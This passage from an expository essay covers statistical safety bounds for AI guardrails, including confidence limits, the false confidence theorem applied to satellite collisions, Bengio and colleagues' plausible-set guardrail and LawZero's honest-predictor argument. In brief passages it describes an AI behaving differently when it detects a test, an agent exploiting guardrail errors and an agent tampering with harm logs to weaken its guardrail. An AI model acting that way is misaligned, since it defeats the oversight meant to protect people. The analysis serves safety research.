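The probability is over the records that a controller with harm rate p might produce, and δ is the error rate, which is 0.05 for a 95 per cent limit.

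In the grid example, the controller passes or fails depending on whether Theory B deserves a weight of 0.0005 or 0.01, and the assessors can't agree on that. They can still compute a confidence limit, because the formula works whatever the true harm rate is. An overconfident developer and its harshest critic get the same limit from the same record. The regulator also knows before any test begins that if she licenses only controllers whose 95 per cent confidence limits are no higher than the harm rate she allows, a controller that exceeds that rate has at most a 5 per cent chance of getting a licence, provided the method's assumptions hold.

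### Three divided by the number of harm-free years

Suppose a controller has harm rate p and one year's outcome doesn't affect another's. It gets through n system-years without a blackout with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent limit is the harm rate at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

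p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. To bring the 95 per cent limit down to one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million harm-free system-years, which would take a fleet of 1,000 copies 3,000 years. If one blackout happens, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million system-years.

The same reasoning puts a number on the word "probably" in the self-driving example from Dalrymple and colleagues, where a million safe miles point to a failure rate below one in a million. A car that fails exactly once per million miles on average covers a million miles safely with probability

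(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

The confidence is therefore 63 per cent. "Probably" is a fair word for that in conversation, but a regulator who relied on this test would pass about 14 per cent of cars with twice the permitted failure rate. At 95 per cent confidence, the lowest limit that a million safe miles can support is three failures per million miles.

### What the 95 per cent refers to

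Computer scientists call guarantees of this form *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. For a harm bound, "approximately" refers to the harm rate the regulator will tolerate, and "probably" refers to the confidence level. A PAC claim therefore contains two probabilities, as in "the harm rate is at most one in a million, with 95 per cent confidence".

The 95 per cent confidence describes the method's error rate, but it is easily misread as the probability that this particular controller is safe. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 designs, all with harm rates slightly above the limit of one in a million, and each goes through 3 million years of testing. About 50 will have clean records and be licensed. The method was wrong in only 5 per cent of its uses, as the stated confidence allows, but all 50 licensed designs break the limit. If the 1,000 designs had all been much safer, nearly all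 would have passed and none of the certificates would have been false. To work out what share of certificates are false, the regulator has to know what mix of designs developers submit, and her opinion about that mix is a prior.

The same thing happens in the grid example. Earlier tests had lowered the engineers' weight on Theory B from 0.01 to 0.0005. Suppose the controller then runs for 3,000 system-years without harm. The 95 per cent limit from that record is just under 1 in 1,000, which excludes Theory B. The engineers' weight on Theory B falls to about 0.000025. But someone who gave it a weight of 0.9 just before those 3,000 years would still give it 0.31 afterwards.

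*Conformal prediction* is a related method that makes a claim about the next case instead of an unknown rate. It only requires the cases to be exchangeable in de Finetti's sense. If exactly one blackout happens in n + 1 exchangeable years, it is equally likely to fall in any of them. The probability that a controller gets through n years without a blackout and then causes one in the next year is therefore at most 1/(n + 1), however dangerous the controller is. The regulator could reduce this bound to one in a million with 999,999 years of testing, a third of what the rule of three requires. However, the bound applies to the probability of both passing the test and causing a blackout the following year. A controller with a 50% chance of causing a blackout each year would almost never pass, but if it did, its chance of causing one the following year would still be 50%.

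Researchers have started to make claims of this kind about language models, and the random draw differs from one claim to the next. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, fix one prompt and ask how likely the model is to give a harmful answer to it. They sample answers, have a classifier or a human moderator label each one, and compute an exact confidence interval from the count. When none of n answers is harmful, their upper limit is

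1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

where α is the error rate, which they halve because they want a lower limit as well. At 99 per cent confidence, this is about 5.3/n. In their example, the model gave no harmful answers at one setting and four at another that made its choice of words more random. The limit applies to that one prompt, and an answer counts as harmful only if the labeller recognises it as such. Their main contribution is a lower bound that is certain to be correct, given the labels. Such a bound can show that a model is dangerous but can't show that it is safe.

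*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a method that trains a language model to be helpful, then checks an upper confidence bound on its "cost", a measure of harmfulness that another model has learned from human preferences. The paper proves that the probability of the method returning an unsafe model is at most a level the user chooses. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that, under stated conditions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause a harmful event with a probability above some threshold even when deployed behind a guardrail. This probability is over all the predictors that training might produce, so the claim is about the training process, although the developer will deploy only one of those predictors.

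### Assumptions in place of a prior

A regulator who doesn't have to trust anyone's prior still has to trust how the developer collected the data, because the rule of three assumes that the years are independent. Suppose that blackouts happen only in heatwaves, and that a heatwave strikes the whole country in one year out of ten. A developer who runs 3,000 copies for a single year without a blackout has 3,000 system-years, which seem to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. But even if every copy would fail in a heatwave, there is a 90 per cent chance that the year has no heatwave and the developer sees no blackouts. The method would then give a false limit 90 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

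The error rate also holds only if the developer doesn't choose which tests to report. If a developer tests 20 versions of a controller, all with harm rates exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one gets a clean record is 64 per cent. A developer who repairs the controller after each failure makes a similar mistake by adding the new version's harmless years to the old version's.

Deployment has to resemble the test as well. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an AI might detect features found only in the test environment and behave differently there. If it did, a clean test record of any length would be no evidence of how it behaves in deployment.

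These assumptions can fail as badly as a prior can, but outsiders can check several of them. An auditor can count how many versions the developer tested and find out whether the trial included a heatwave, but can't consult a similar record to find out whether 0.01 was the right prior weight for the shared fault.

### Three million simulated years

Instead of waiting 3,000 years, a developer can simulate 3 million years in a world model, perhaps in an afternoon. If the model contains only Theory A, there is about a 97 per cent chance that the simulation will produce no blackouts, in which case the developer can report with 95 per cent confidence that the harm probability is below one in a million. That claim is true of the model, and would be even if the real grid had the shared fault, because the simulated years are drawn from the model's probabilities. Running many simulations limits only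 the error that comes from simulating a finite number of years.

With about 21 million harm-free runs, the developer could lower δ to one in a billion. That would make the certificate look much more impressive without improving anyone's understanding of the grid.

The simulation could instead use the posterior weights to pick Theory A or B separately for each year. The blackout probability per simulated year would then be the predictive harm probability of 5.1 in 10 million. Three million runs would contain about 1.5 blackouts on average, with only a 22 per cent chance of none, so the developer would usually need more runs to show that the probability was below the limit. But that probability depends on the weight of 0.0005, so the regulator again has to trust a prior, even though the certificate gives a frequentist confidence level.

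### When confidence and credible limits agree

A confidence limit and a credible limit can be the same number. Suppose a Bayesian starts with a uniform prior, which spreads credence evenly over all harm rates from 0 to 1. After n harm-free years, her posterior probability that the rate is above u is (1 − u)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this to 0.05 gives a credible limit of about 3/(n + 1), which is the rule of three with one extra year. With 3 million years of data, the difference is negligible.

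Anyone who reads 95 per cent confidence as a 95 per cent probability after a clean record is therefore reasoning almost exactly like this Bayesian. But a uniform prior gives a probability of one half to harm rates above one blackout every two years, which nobody believes about a grid controller. The engineers instead gave Theory A a weight of 0.99 before seeing any data, so their 95 per cent credible limit was already 1 in 100 million, whereas a confidence limit with no data is 1, which excludes no harm rate.

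In *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, Carmichael and Williams (2018) give an example with one unknown quantity where a standard prior makes the two kinds of limit agree exactly. They find that the most extreme disagreements arise when several unknowns combine non-linearly, for example by multiplication. World models often combine unknowns this way, as when the Markov model of the grid multiplies the probability of a fault by the probability that recovery fails.

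### Satellites that look safer when the tracking is worse

To decide whether to move a satellite that may be about to hit another object, operators estimate both objects' positions from noisy tracking data and compute the probability of a collision. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2019) examines how worse data can make a collision look less likely.

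Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, use a simplified version with two dimensions. The satellites collide if they pass within a distance R of each other, where R is their combined radius. The tracking measures their separation along each axis with a random error of standard deviation σ. With a flat prior, which favours no position over any other, the posterior is a bell-shaped cloud of width σ around the measured separation. The computed collision probability is highest when the measured separation is exactly zero, and it then equals

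1 − exp(−R² / 2σ²)

If R is 10 metres, the largest collision probability that any measurement can produce is as follows:

| Tracking error (σ) | Highest possible collision probability |
|---|---|
| 10 metres | 39 per cent |
| 100 metres | 0.5 per cent |
| 1 kilometre | 1 in 20,000 |
| 7.1 kilometres | 1 in a million |

Balch and colleagues point out that when the tracking error is ten times the satellites' combined radius, operators will always be at least 99.5 per cent sure that the satellites will miss each other. With an error of 7.1 kilometres, every pair of satellites would meet a collision probability limit of one in a million, including pairs heading straight for each other. Carmichael and Williams trace this to the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Noise spreads the probability over more positions, which makes a collision less probable, so a safe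 pass has to become more probable. Someone using a credal set can avoid this by giving both outcomes a low lower probability.

Cunen and colleagues simulated 100,000 sets of measurements at each of several noise levels, for satellites that were only just on a collision course. The noisier the data, the higher the Bayesian probability of a miss. The researchers compared this probability with a *confidence distribution*, which looks like a posterior but yields limits with the right error rate at every confidence level. The confidence distribution gave more than 95 per cent confidence in a miss for only 5 per cent of the datasets. In one example, it gave 22 per cent confidence in a collision, while the Bayesian probability was slightly under 5 per cent.

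The *false confidence theorem* generalises the problem. If the posterior for an unknown quantity spreads its probability smoothly, with no infinitely sharp peaks, then for any true value of the quantity there is a false claim about it to which the posterior will almost certainly assign a high probability. "Almost certainly" and "high" can both be as close to 100 per cent as one likes. The proof uses a region around the true value so small that the posterior can assign only a little probability to it. The posterior therefore assigns nearly all its probability to the false claim that the true value lies outside that region.

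The false confidence theorem matters when the false claim is one that people care about, such as "these satellites will miss each other". Carmichael and Williams think that the mere existence of false claims that get a high probability is no cause for alarm. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning* makes a similar point by comparing the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would reasonably have been nearly certain that the bullet would land outside the circle.

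The comment also replies that collisions are rare among pairs of satellites, so someone who knows almost nothing about a particular pair should think a collision unlikely. Suppose operators track a million encounters so badly that each gets a collision probability of 1 in 20,000, and 50 of them end in collisions. The probabilities were right on average, which is what matters to a Bayesian asking how often satellites collide after receiving a reassuring figure. But the operators were 99.995 per cent sure of a miss in all 50 cases that ended in a collision, and a frequentist would object to this because the frequentist asks how often satellites on a collision course receive a reassuring figure.

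The Bayesian's answer is more useful for estimating total losses, provided the average is right. Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that it may not be, because the sum of collision probabilities may not match the true long-run frequency of collisions. The frequentist's answer matters more if the figure is meant as an alarm, since an alarm that never sounds for a real collision is useless, however rare collisions are.

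People who assess satellite collision risk still use the collision probability. Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, accept that it can give a false sense of safety when positions are very uncertain, but conclude that operators deciding whether to move a satellite should treat such probabilities like any others. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, complain that many proposed replacements cover only the theory and ignore the practical problems of adoption. According to Cunen and colleagues, experienced assessors take a high collision probability as a sign of danger but don't take a low one as a guarantee of safety.

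The satellite problem deserves more attention for harm bounds than it gets for satellites, because a harm bound is a low probability that somebody wants to use as a guarantee of safety. Poor data makes the satellites look safe because the flat prior spreads its probability over a vast area in which nearly every position is harmless. Not every Bayesian bound has this flaw. The theorem doesn't cover the grid example, where all the probability sits on two exact harm rates, and poor data wouldn't help that controller pass. Without the tests, Theory B would keep its prior weight of 0.01, and the predictive harm probability would be about 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit. A regulator can look for the flaw in a world model by making the data noisier and checking whether the computed harm probability falls.

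### A prior that nobody has to believe

PAC-Bayes bounds combine a prior with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose a developer wants to choose one of many candidate AI monitors after seeing how they all perform on the same n cases. The rule of three no longer applies to the winner, because with enough candidates one of them will have a clean record by luck. Before looking at the data, the developer therefore gives each candidate a weight w, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allows the limit for that candidate to fail with probability δ × w. The probability that any of the limits fails is then at most δ, so the developer can pick whichever candidate it likes. If the chosen one made no mistakes, the limit on its error rate is about

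(ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / n

With only one candidate, w is 1 and the formula gives the rule of three again. For a candidate with a weight of one in a million, the 3 in that rule becomes about 17.

The weights are a prior, but nobody has to believe them. The developer only has to fix them before seeing the data. A badly chosen prior makes the limit higher without making it wrong more often. With a credible limit, a bad prior can increase the error rate, and the guarantee that Bengio and colleagues derive gets weaker as the true theory's prior weight shrinks.

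Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply this idea to language models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. They adjust an existing judge slightly with new examples, and give more prior weight to adjustments that take fewer bits to describe. This lets them use the same examples for training and for the certificate, whereas conformal prediction needs labelled examples held out of training. With about 300,000 examples, the adjustments made by a common training method took so many bits to describe that the certificate allowed an error rate of 100 per cent. Their most compressed method lowered this limit to between 17 and 23 per cent, depending on the judge, with 95 per cent confidence.

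Most of what remains comes from the judges' mistakes, but even a perfect record would not have brought the limit near one in a million. One of the compressed adjustments takes 80 bits, or about 91 with the code that marks its length, so its weight is 1 in 2⁹¹. With that weight and no mistakes in 300,000 cases, the formula above gives a limit of about 1 in 4,500. Lamb and colleagues also require that the model under supervision, its settings and the mix of prompts stay as they were when the developer collected the examples. If any of them changes, the developer has to compute the certificate again.

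A certified error rate for a judge is also not a harm bound, because it is measured over all answers, and most answers may be harmless. If one answer in a million is harmful, a judge that approves everything has an error rate of one in a million but blocks no harmful answers.

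## A Bayesian limit on harm under the unknown true theory

A confidence limit needs no prior, but a developer who relies on one may have to wait for 3 million harm-free system-years. Bengio and colleagues, in their paper on the Bayesian oracle (2024; conference proceedings 2025), keep the confidence limit's known error rate but use posterior weights to shorten the wait. They select the plausible theories by weight and take the highest harm probability among them. They prove that the true harm probability exceeds this value with probability at most δ, which is chosen.

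The paper starts with a set of theories, one of which is correct, though we don't know which. Instead of combining the theories' predictions, we could use the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. This never underestimates the probability of harm, because the correct theory is in the set and can't predict a higher one. But a single implausible theory could then rule out every action, so we need a way to exclude theories that fit the evidence badly. Most of the paper is about how to do this without excluding the correct theory.

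In the paper's design, a guardrail applies the bound to each action an AI proposes. Harm is a yes-or-no event, and every theory must assign it a probability. Developers need a source of data about harm, which the paper leaves to future work, but they don't have to write a formal safety rule. In the grid example, the action is to run the controller for a year.

### Independent data

Suppose that every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution, as when engineers test safeguards picked at random from one production line. Suppose also that the theories are countable, so they can be put in a numbered list, and that no two describe the same distribution. If the true theory has a prior weight above zero, its posterior weight approaches 1 with probability 1. On average, each observation increases the logarithm of the ratio of the true theory's weight to a rival's by their relative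 entropy, a fixed amount that measures how easily data can tell the two apart.

The bound comes from a cautious theory, the one with the largest value of

P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory)

Bengio and colleagues prove that, after some finite number of observations, the cautious theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true theory's. The cautious theory is the one with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. With enough data, the true theory has the largest posterior weight, so another theory can have a larger product only if its harm probability is higher.

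In the grid example, the product is about 1 in 100 million for Theory A and 5 in 10 million for Theory B, so B is the cautious theory and the bound is 1 in 1,000. After about 3,900 system-years without a blackout, B's weight would fall below 1 in 100,000. A would then become the cautious theory, and the bound would drop to 1 in 100 million. But if B is true, there is still a 2 per cent chance of such a run, and in that case the new bound would be too low by a factor of 100,000.

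This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the bound is correct from some point onwards. The next blackout would restore B's weight and correct the bound. But nobody can tell from the data whether that point has passed, so a regulator can't use this version of the result to certify anything.

### How far the true theory can fall

Independence is unrealistic for a controller because its observations depend on its earlier actions. Bengio and colleagues therefore also consider theories that describe a whole sequence of observations, each of which may depend on all the earlier ones. The true theory's weight no longer has to approach 1, but it is unlikely to shrink toward 0.

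To see why, take the number 1 divided by the true theory's weight. Suppose B is true and has a weight of 0.01, so the number is 100. Engineers run a test that the safeguards always pass under A and pass half the time under B. If they pass, B's weight falls to about 0.005 and the number rises to 199. If they fail, A is refuted, B's weight becomes 1 and so does the number. Since B is true, each result has a probability of one half, and the average is

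(199 + 1) / 2 = 100

which is where the number started. The general proof works the same way. The number may rise or fall, but it can't rise on average, which makes it what mathematicians call a *supermartingale*.

Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price from which no buyer can expect to profit. If the price had more than a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, someone could buy the share, wait for that moment to sell, and expect to make money. The chance must therefore be at most 5 per cent. For a general δ, this means that with probability at least 1 − δ,

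P(true theory | data) ≥ δ × P(true theory)

at every moment, however long the data keep coming. On the right is the prior weight.

If B is true and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that B's weight never falls below 0.0005. The tests in the grid example lowered it from 0.01 to about 0.000505, just above that floor. This could happen with B true if the test results were certain under A and had a 5 per cent probability under B. If A and B agreed about everything the engineers observed afterwards, B's weight would stay near the floor for ever. Bengio and colleagues use a similar example to show that no higher floor holds in general.

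### The plausible set

The next step is to choose a plausible set of theories. The theories are ranked by posterior weight, highest first, and a theory belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. With α = 1, only the top theory qualifies. A smaller α admits more theories, but always a finite number. Every theory with a weight of at least α is included, because the combined weight can't exceed 1.

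If α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory therefore stays in the plausible set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ highest P(harm | theory) in the plausible set

for every action the guardrail might consider.

In the grid example, the regulator doesn't know which theory is true, but each theory had a prior weight of at least 0.01. With δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. B's weight of 0.000505 exceeds that, so B stays in the plausible set and the bound is 1 in 1,000. The controller fails on this bound, although it would pass on its predictive harm probability.

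B stays in the set by a very small margin in the weights. If α is 0.000499, another twelve harm-free system-years would push B out, and the bound would fall to 1 in 100 million. Twelve harm-free years are very weak evidence against a fault that causes a blackout once in a thousand years. The guarantee allows the drop because, if B is true, the engineers would wrongly exclude it on all the evidence together in at most 5 per cent of cases.

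As with a confidence limit, that 5 per cent is the method's error rate, not the engineers' probability that B is true. Unlike the rule of three, the guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, so a developer can recompute the bound every day and stop when it is low without raising the error rate.

Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker bound that doesn't require a plausible set. It is the largest product of a theory's posterior weight and its harm probability, divided by δ times the true theory's prior weight. In the grid example, this is 5 in 10 million times 2,000, which is again about 1 in 1,000. But if later evidence eliminated B, the weaker bound would still be 1 in 50,000, twenty times the limit. With larger harm probabilities, it can exceed 1.

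### What one in a million requires

With a bound of 1 in 100 million and a 5 per cent error rate, the probability that a controller passes and then causes a blackout the next year could be about 1 in 20, by the same arithmetic that turns a credible limit into an average. To certify an overall probability of harm below one in a million, the developer needs the error rate δ itself to be below one in a million.

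With a prior weight of at least 0.01 on the truth, α must then be below 1 in 100 million. B would leave the plausible set only after about 10,800 more harm-free system-years. That is far less than 3 million only because the model has no theories with harm rates between those of A and B. If it included a theory with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 and a prior weight of 0.01, ruling that theory out through harm-free operation alone would take about 1.4 million system-years.

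In the two-theory model, the worst harm rate is 1 in 1,000, so the probability of harm can't exceed that even if the bound fails, and a δ just under 1 in 1,000 would be enough. This shortcut wouldn't work in a realistic model, which would need to include theories under which harm is almost certain.

One δ covers all the actions, but the harm that the threshold permits for each action adds up over a year of hourly actions, just as errors in the world model do.

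### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit problem small enough for exact calculation. Each of the bandit's ten arms has a random list of ten zeros and ones, which the agent can see. One more list of ten zeros and ones, hidden from the agent, determines the rewards. An arm's average reward is the number of places where its list and the hidden list both have a 1, and the actual reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and the agent starts by giving them equal weight.

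If a reward exceeds a certain level, the bandit explodes and the agent dies. The researchers set that level at roughly the mean reward expected from the best arm, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts up to 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, at several thresholds for the harm probability.

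| Guardrail | Harm probability it compares with the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The true one, which a real guardrail wouldn't know | Almost no deaths at low thresholds |
| Posterior predictive | The average over all theories | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones |
| Cautious theory | The one under the theory with the largest product of weight and harm | Few deaths and little reward |
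| Plausible set | The highest in the set | Depends on α |

With α close to 1, the plausible-set guardrail rarely rejected an arm, and the agent often died. The extra risk increased its reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 0.1 the agent died so early that its reward began to fall. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected nearly every arm, so the agent seldom died but earned little reward. Intermediate values of α gave results similar to those of the posterior predictive guardrail, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward.

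A threshold of 0.1 is very lax for a sequence of 25 actions. If each action has a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, the agent dies with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 per cent. Many agents died at this threshold even with the cheating guardrail.

The true theory's prior weight is 1/1,024, so an error rate of 5 per cent requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000. The guardrail rejected almost every action at that end of the range. The experiment therefore suggests that an agent is unlikely to be useful while meeting the guarantee, at least where profit and danger are as closely linked as they are here.

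The researchers also checked how often the plausible-set bound was high enough when the agent chose arms at random, with no guardrail and no deaths. At larger values of α, the bound exceeded the true harm probability much more often than the theorem guarantees. But it was usually too low for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, and the good overall result came from less dangerous arms.

These results don't contradict the theorem, because the values of α were too large to meet its condition. When α is small enough, there is a 1 − δ probability that the bound is high enough for every action, including the most dangerous ones. But a developer might choose a larger α because it performs well in tests, even though the guardrail could be right about 95 actions in 100 and wrong about the five that could kill someone.

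### A prior weight for the truth

To choose α, a developer needs a known lower bound on the true theory's prior weight. The bandit's designers know that this bound is 1/1,024. In the grid example, the bound is 0.01 only if one of the two theories is true.

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggested that a general-purpose AI give shorter theories more weight, for example in proportion to 2⁻ᴸ for a theory that takes L bits to describe. A 30-bit theory would get a weight of roughly 1 in a billion. If that theory were true, a 5 per cent error rate would require α to be below about 1 in 21 billion. Thirty bits is too few to store four characters of ordinary text, so a theory of a whole power grid would need a far smaller α.

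If the true theory has no prior weight, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and two wrong theories, for example that the probability of heads is 0.6 or that it is 0.4. Each head multiplies the odds of the 0.6 theory against the 0.4 theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Whenever heads are ten ahead, the 0.6 theory has a weight of about 98 per cent. Sooner or later tails will be ten ahead, and the 0.4 theory will have that weight instead. If the two theories implied different harm rates, the bound could swing between two wrong rates for ever.

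*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the theorem, argues that nobody can check this condition independently of the guarantee. A developer would have to verify that the set of theories includes a correct model of everything relevant to harm, which is the safety problem the bound was meant to address. The note adds that when the condition fails, the theorem provides no weaker guarantee.

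The charge of circularity seems fair for an AI that acts in the open world. It is a weaker objection for a power grid, where engineers can inspect the equipment and list the ways it might fail. They can then use the theorem to work out how small a posterior weight must be for them to safely ignore it.

A slightly weaker assumption is enough, contrary to the claim that none is available. Suppose the true theory has no prior weight, but a similar theory does, and the similar theory always gives the observed data at least half the probability that the true theory gives them. If the developer halves α, the same proof works for the similar theory, and the bound holds as long as that theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true one. But small errors compound. If the similar theory makes each observation 0.1 per cent less probable than the true theory does, it makes a sequence of 10,000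 observations about 22,000 times less probable.

Continuous quantities raise a similar difficulty. If Theory B allowed any harm rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, with its prior weight spread smoothly over that range, each exact rate would have a prior weight of zero and the theorem wouldn't apply. The engineers could round the rates to a finite list, but the true rate would probably lie between two entries, so they would again be relying on a stand-in.

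### Finding the dangerous theories, and only those

Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that estimates of the posterior can improve with more computing power alone, without more data. Such guardrails could therefore become safer as computers get faster. But the theories that determine the bound may have very little weight, which makes them hard to find. A program that samples 1,000 theories from the engineers' posterior has a 60 per cent chance of missing Theory B. It needs about 6,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of finding B, and about 300 million for the same chance of finding a theory with a weight of 1 in 100 million.

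Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to search for cautious theories directly. They also hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations, because a complete theory may be too large to work with. Any learned estimator will make mistakes, and the agent whose actions it checks might learn to exploit them.

The guardrail can also be too cautious. For example, a theory could agree with Theory A until next 1 March and then predict a blackout if the controller is running. No observation before that date favours A over this theory. If the prior gave the theory enough weight, it stays in the plausible set and the guardrail keeps the controller switched off on 1 March, so nobody finds out that the theory was wrong. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit this overcaution, though they suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

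### Harm that nobody records

More data can also fail to separate a theory about harm from a theory about records of harm. Suppose two theories are identical except that "harm" means a blackout in one and an entry in the grid's log recording a blackout in the other. As long as the log is accurate, every observation is equally probable under both theories, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value.

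If the log misses a blackout, the evidence favors the wrong theory. The theory about records predicts the missing entry, so the theory about real blackouts loses weight, perhaps a great deal. An agent that tampered with the log could therefore make the guardrail less likely to block actions that would cause real blackouts in future.

Bengio and colleagues propose stopping the first act of tampering. Until the log fails, both theories remain in the plausible set with a probability that approaches 1 as α shrinks. The guardrail can reject the first attempt if somebody has included tampering in the definition of harm used by the theory about real blackouts. The log must also not fail by accident first, because a software bug that deletes one blackout would shift the weights just as tampering does.

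The problem also affects the theorem's guarantee, because the "true theory" is the one that generates the data. If the data are log entries, the true theory describes the log, and a correct bound on the probability of a recorded blackout may not bound the probability of an actual blackout.

### LawZero's later argument

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, has since proposed a way to separate events from records of them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the researchers would label most training data as claims made by a source. A log entry would become "the log recorded no blackout". Whether a blackout happened would be a separate unknown, which the predictor would estimate and people could ask about directly.

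This doesn't guarantee that the predictor reveals everything it has learned. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) says that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. The LawZero paper acknowledges that a predictor could still hold information that it can't express in words.

The paper also drops the bound on harm under the unknown true theory. It counts a predictor as dangerous if, according to the exact posterior, deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of harm too much compared with giving no answers. This avoids having to assume a prior weight for the true theory, but the safety claim now depends on how accurate the posterior is. If Theory B is true, the engineers' posterior still gives a harm probability of 5.1 in 10 million, while the real rate is 1 in 1,000. The authors say that their theorems don't settle whether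 the posterior recognises the relevant hazards.

A limit on the increase in log-odds is also relative. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7, whether the starting probability was one in a billion or one in a thousand. Even when the guardrail uses the exact posterior, the paper's argument also depends on the assumption that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk.

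Their main theorem bounds the probability of training a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised predictors with similar training error, and the factor by which training might increase that share. They admit that nobody can compute either number directly. Experiments could show that the share is too large, but couldn't by themselves certify that it is small.

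They expect the share to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 10,000 turns of conversation. If 1 per cent of predictors made each error, independently, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence the share could be far larger, because one mistaken idea about vulnerable people might cause all 10,000 errors, just as one shared fault disables both safeguards under Theory B.

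LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument covers the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, but not deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes, such as overlooking a fault that the safeguards share, as an engineer might.

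## How much of the number comes from the prior

The engineers' figure of 5.1 in 10 million depends partly on the prior weight of 0.01 they gave the shared fault, a judgement they made before any test. If a model allows every harm rate from 0 to 1, the analyst needs a prior over all of them, and that prior can almost entirely determine the answer.

Suppose a controller has run for 1,000 system-years without a blackout, and three analysts want the predictive harm probability for next year. Each uses a *beta* prior, a curve over the possible harm rates whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. After k blackouts in n system-years, the probability of a blackout next year is

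(a + k) / (a + b + n)

A beta prior therefore works like an imaginary record of *a* blackouts and *b* harmless years, which the analyst adds to the real one. The uniform prior has *a* = *b* = 1. The Jeffreys prior has *a* = *b* = 0.5 and leads to the same conclusions whichever scale the analyst uses for the rate. The last analyst picks *a* = 0.001 and *b* = 1.

| Prior | Harm probability before any data | After 1,000 years without a blackout | After 1,000 years with one blackout |
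|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,002 | 1 in 501 |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,002 | 1 in 667 |
| Beta(0.001, 1) | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 1,001,001 | 1 in 1,000 |

On the same clean record, the controller meets the limit of one in a million under the Beta(0.001, 1) prior and misses it by a factor of about 1,000 under the uniform one. This is because when k is zero, the top of the fraction is just a, which the analyst chooses. If the 1,000 years had brought 100 minor faults, all three analysts would put the probability of a minor fault next year at about 1 in 10, because adding 1 or 0.001 to 100 barely changes it. Statisticians call this washing out the prior. Years without harm don't have this effect, and the uniform and Beta(0.001, 1) analysts, who differed by a factor of 500 before the trial, differ by a factor of 1,000 after it.

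Anyone who adopts the Beta(0.001, 1) prior is 98.6 per cent sure, before seeing any data, that the harm rate is below one in a million, and 79 per cent sure that it is below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The formula doesn't make this obvious. These are implausibly strong claims about a power grid, but a thousand years without harm would not contradict them.

The assessors in the grid example have a milder version of this problem. Their weights on the shared fault ranged from 0.002 to 0.17 before the tests and from 0.0001 to 0.01 after them, so the highest weight is still roughly a hundred times the lowest. Another 100 harm-free system-years would lower the engineers' weight only from 0.0005 to about 0.00045, because such a run has a 90 per cent probability even if the fault exists. The most pessimistic assessor would need about 2,300 harm-free system-years before she agreed that the controller meets the limit.

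A single blackout would make the assessors' estimates converge much faster. The most optimistic assessor would raise the weight on the shared fault to 0.91, and the most pessimistic would raise it to 0.999. But the regulator wants to prevent a blackout, so she has to decide while their estimates still depend on their priors.

### Trying every reasonable prior

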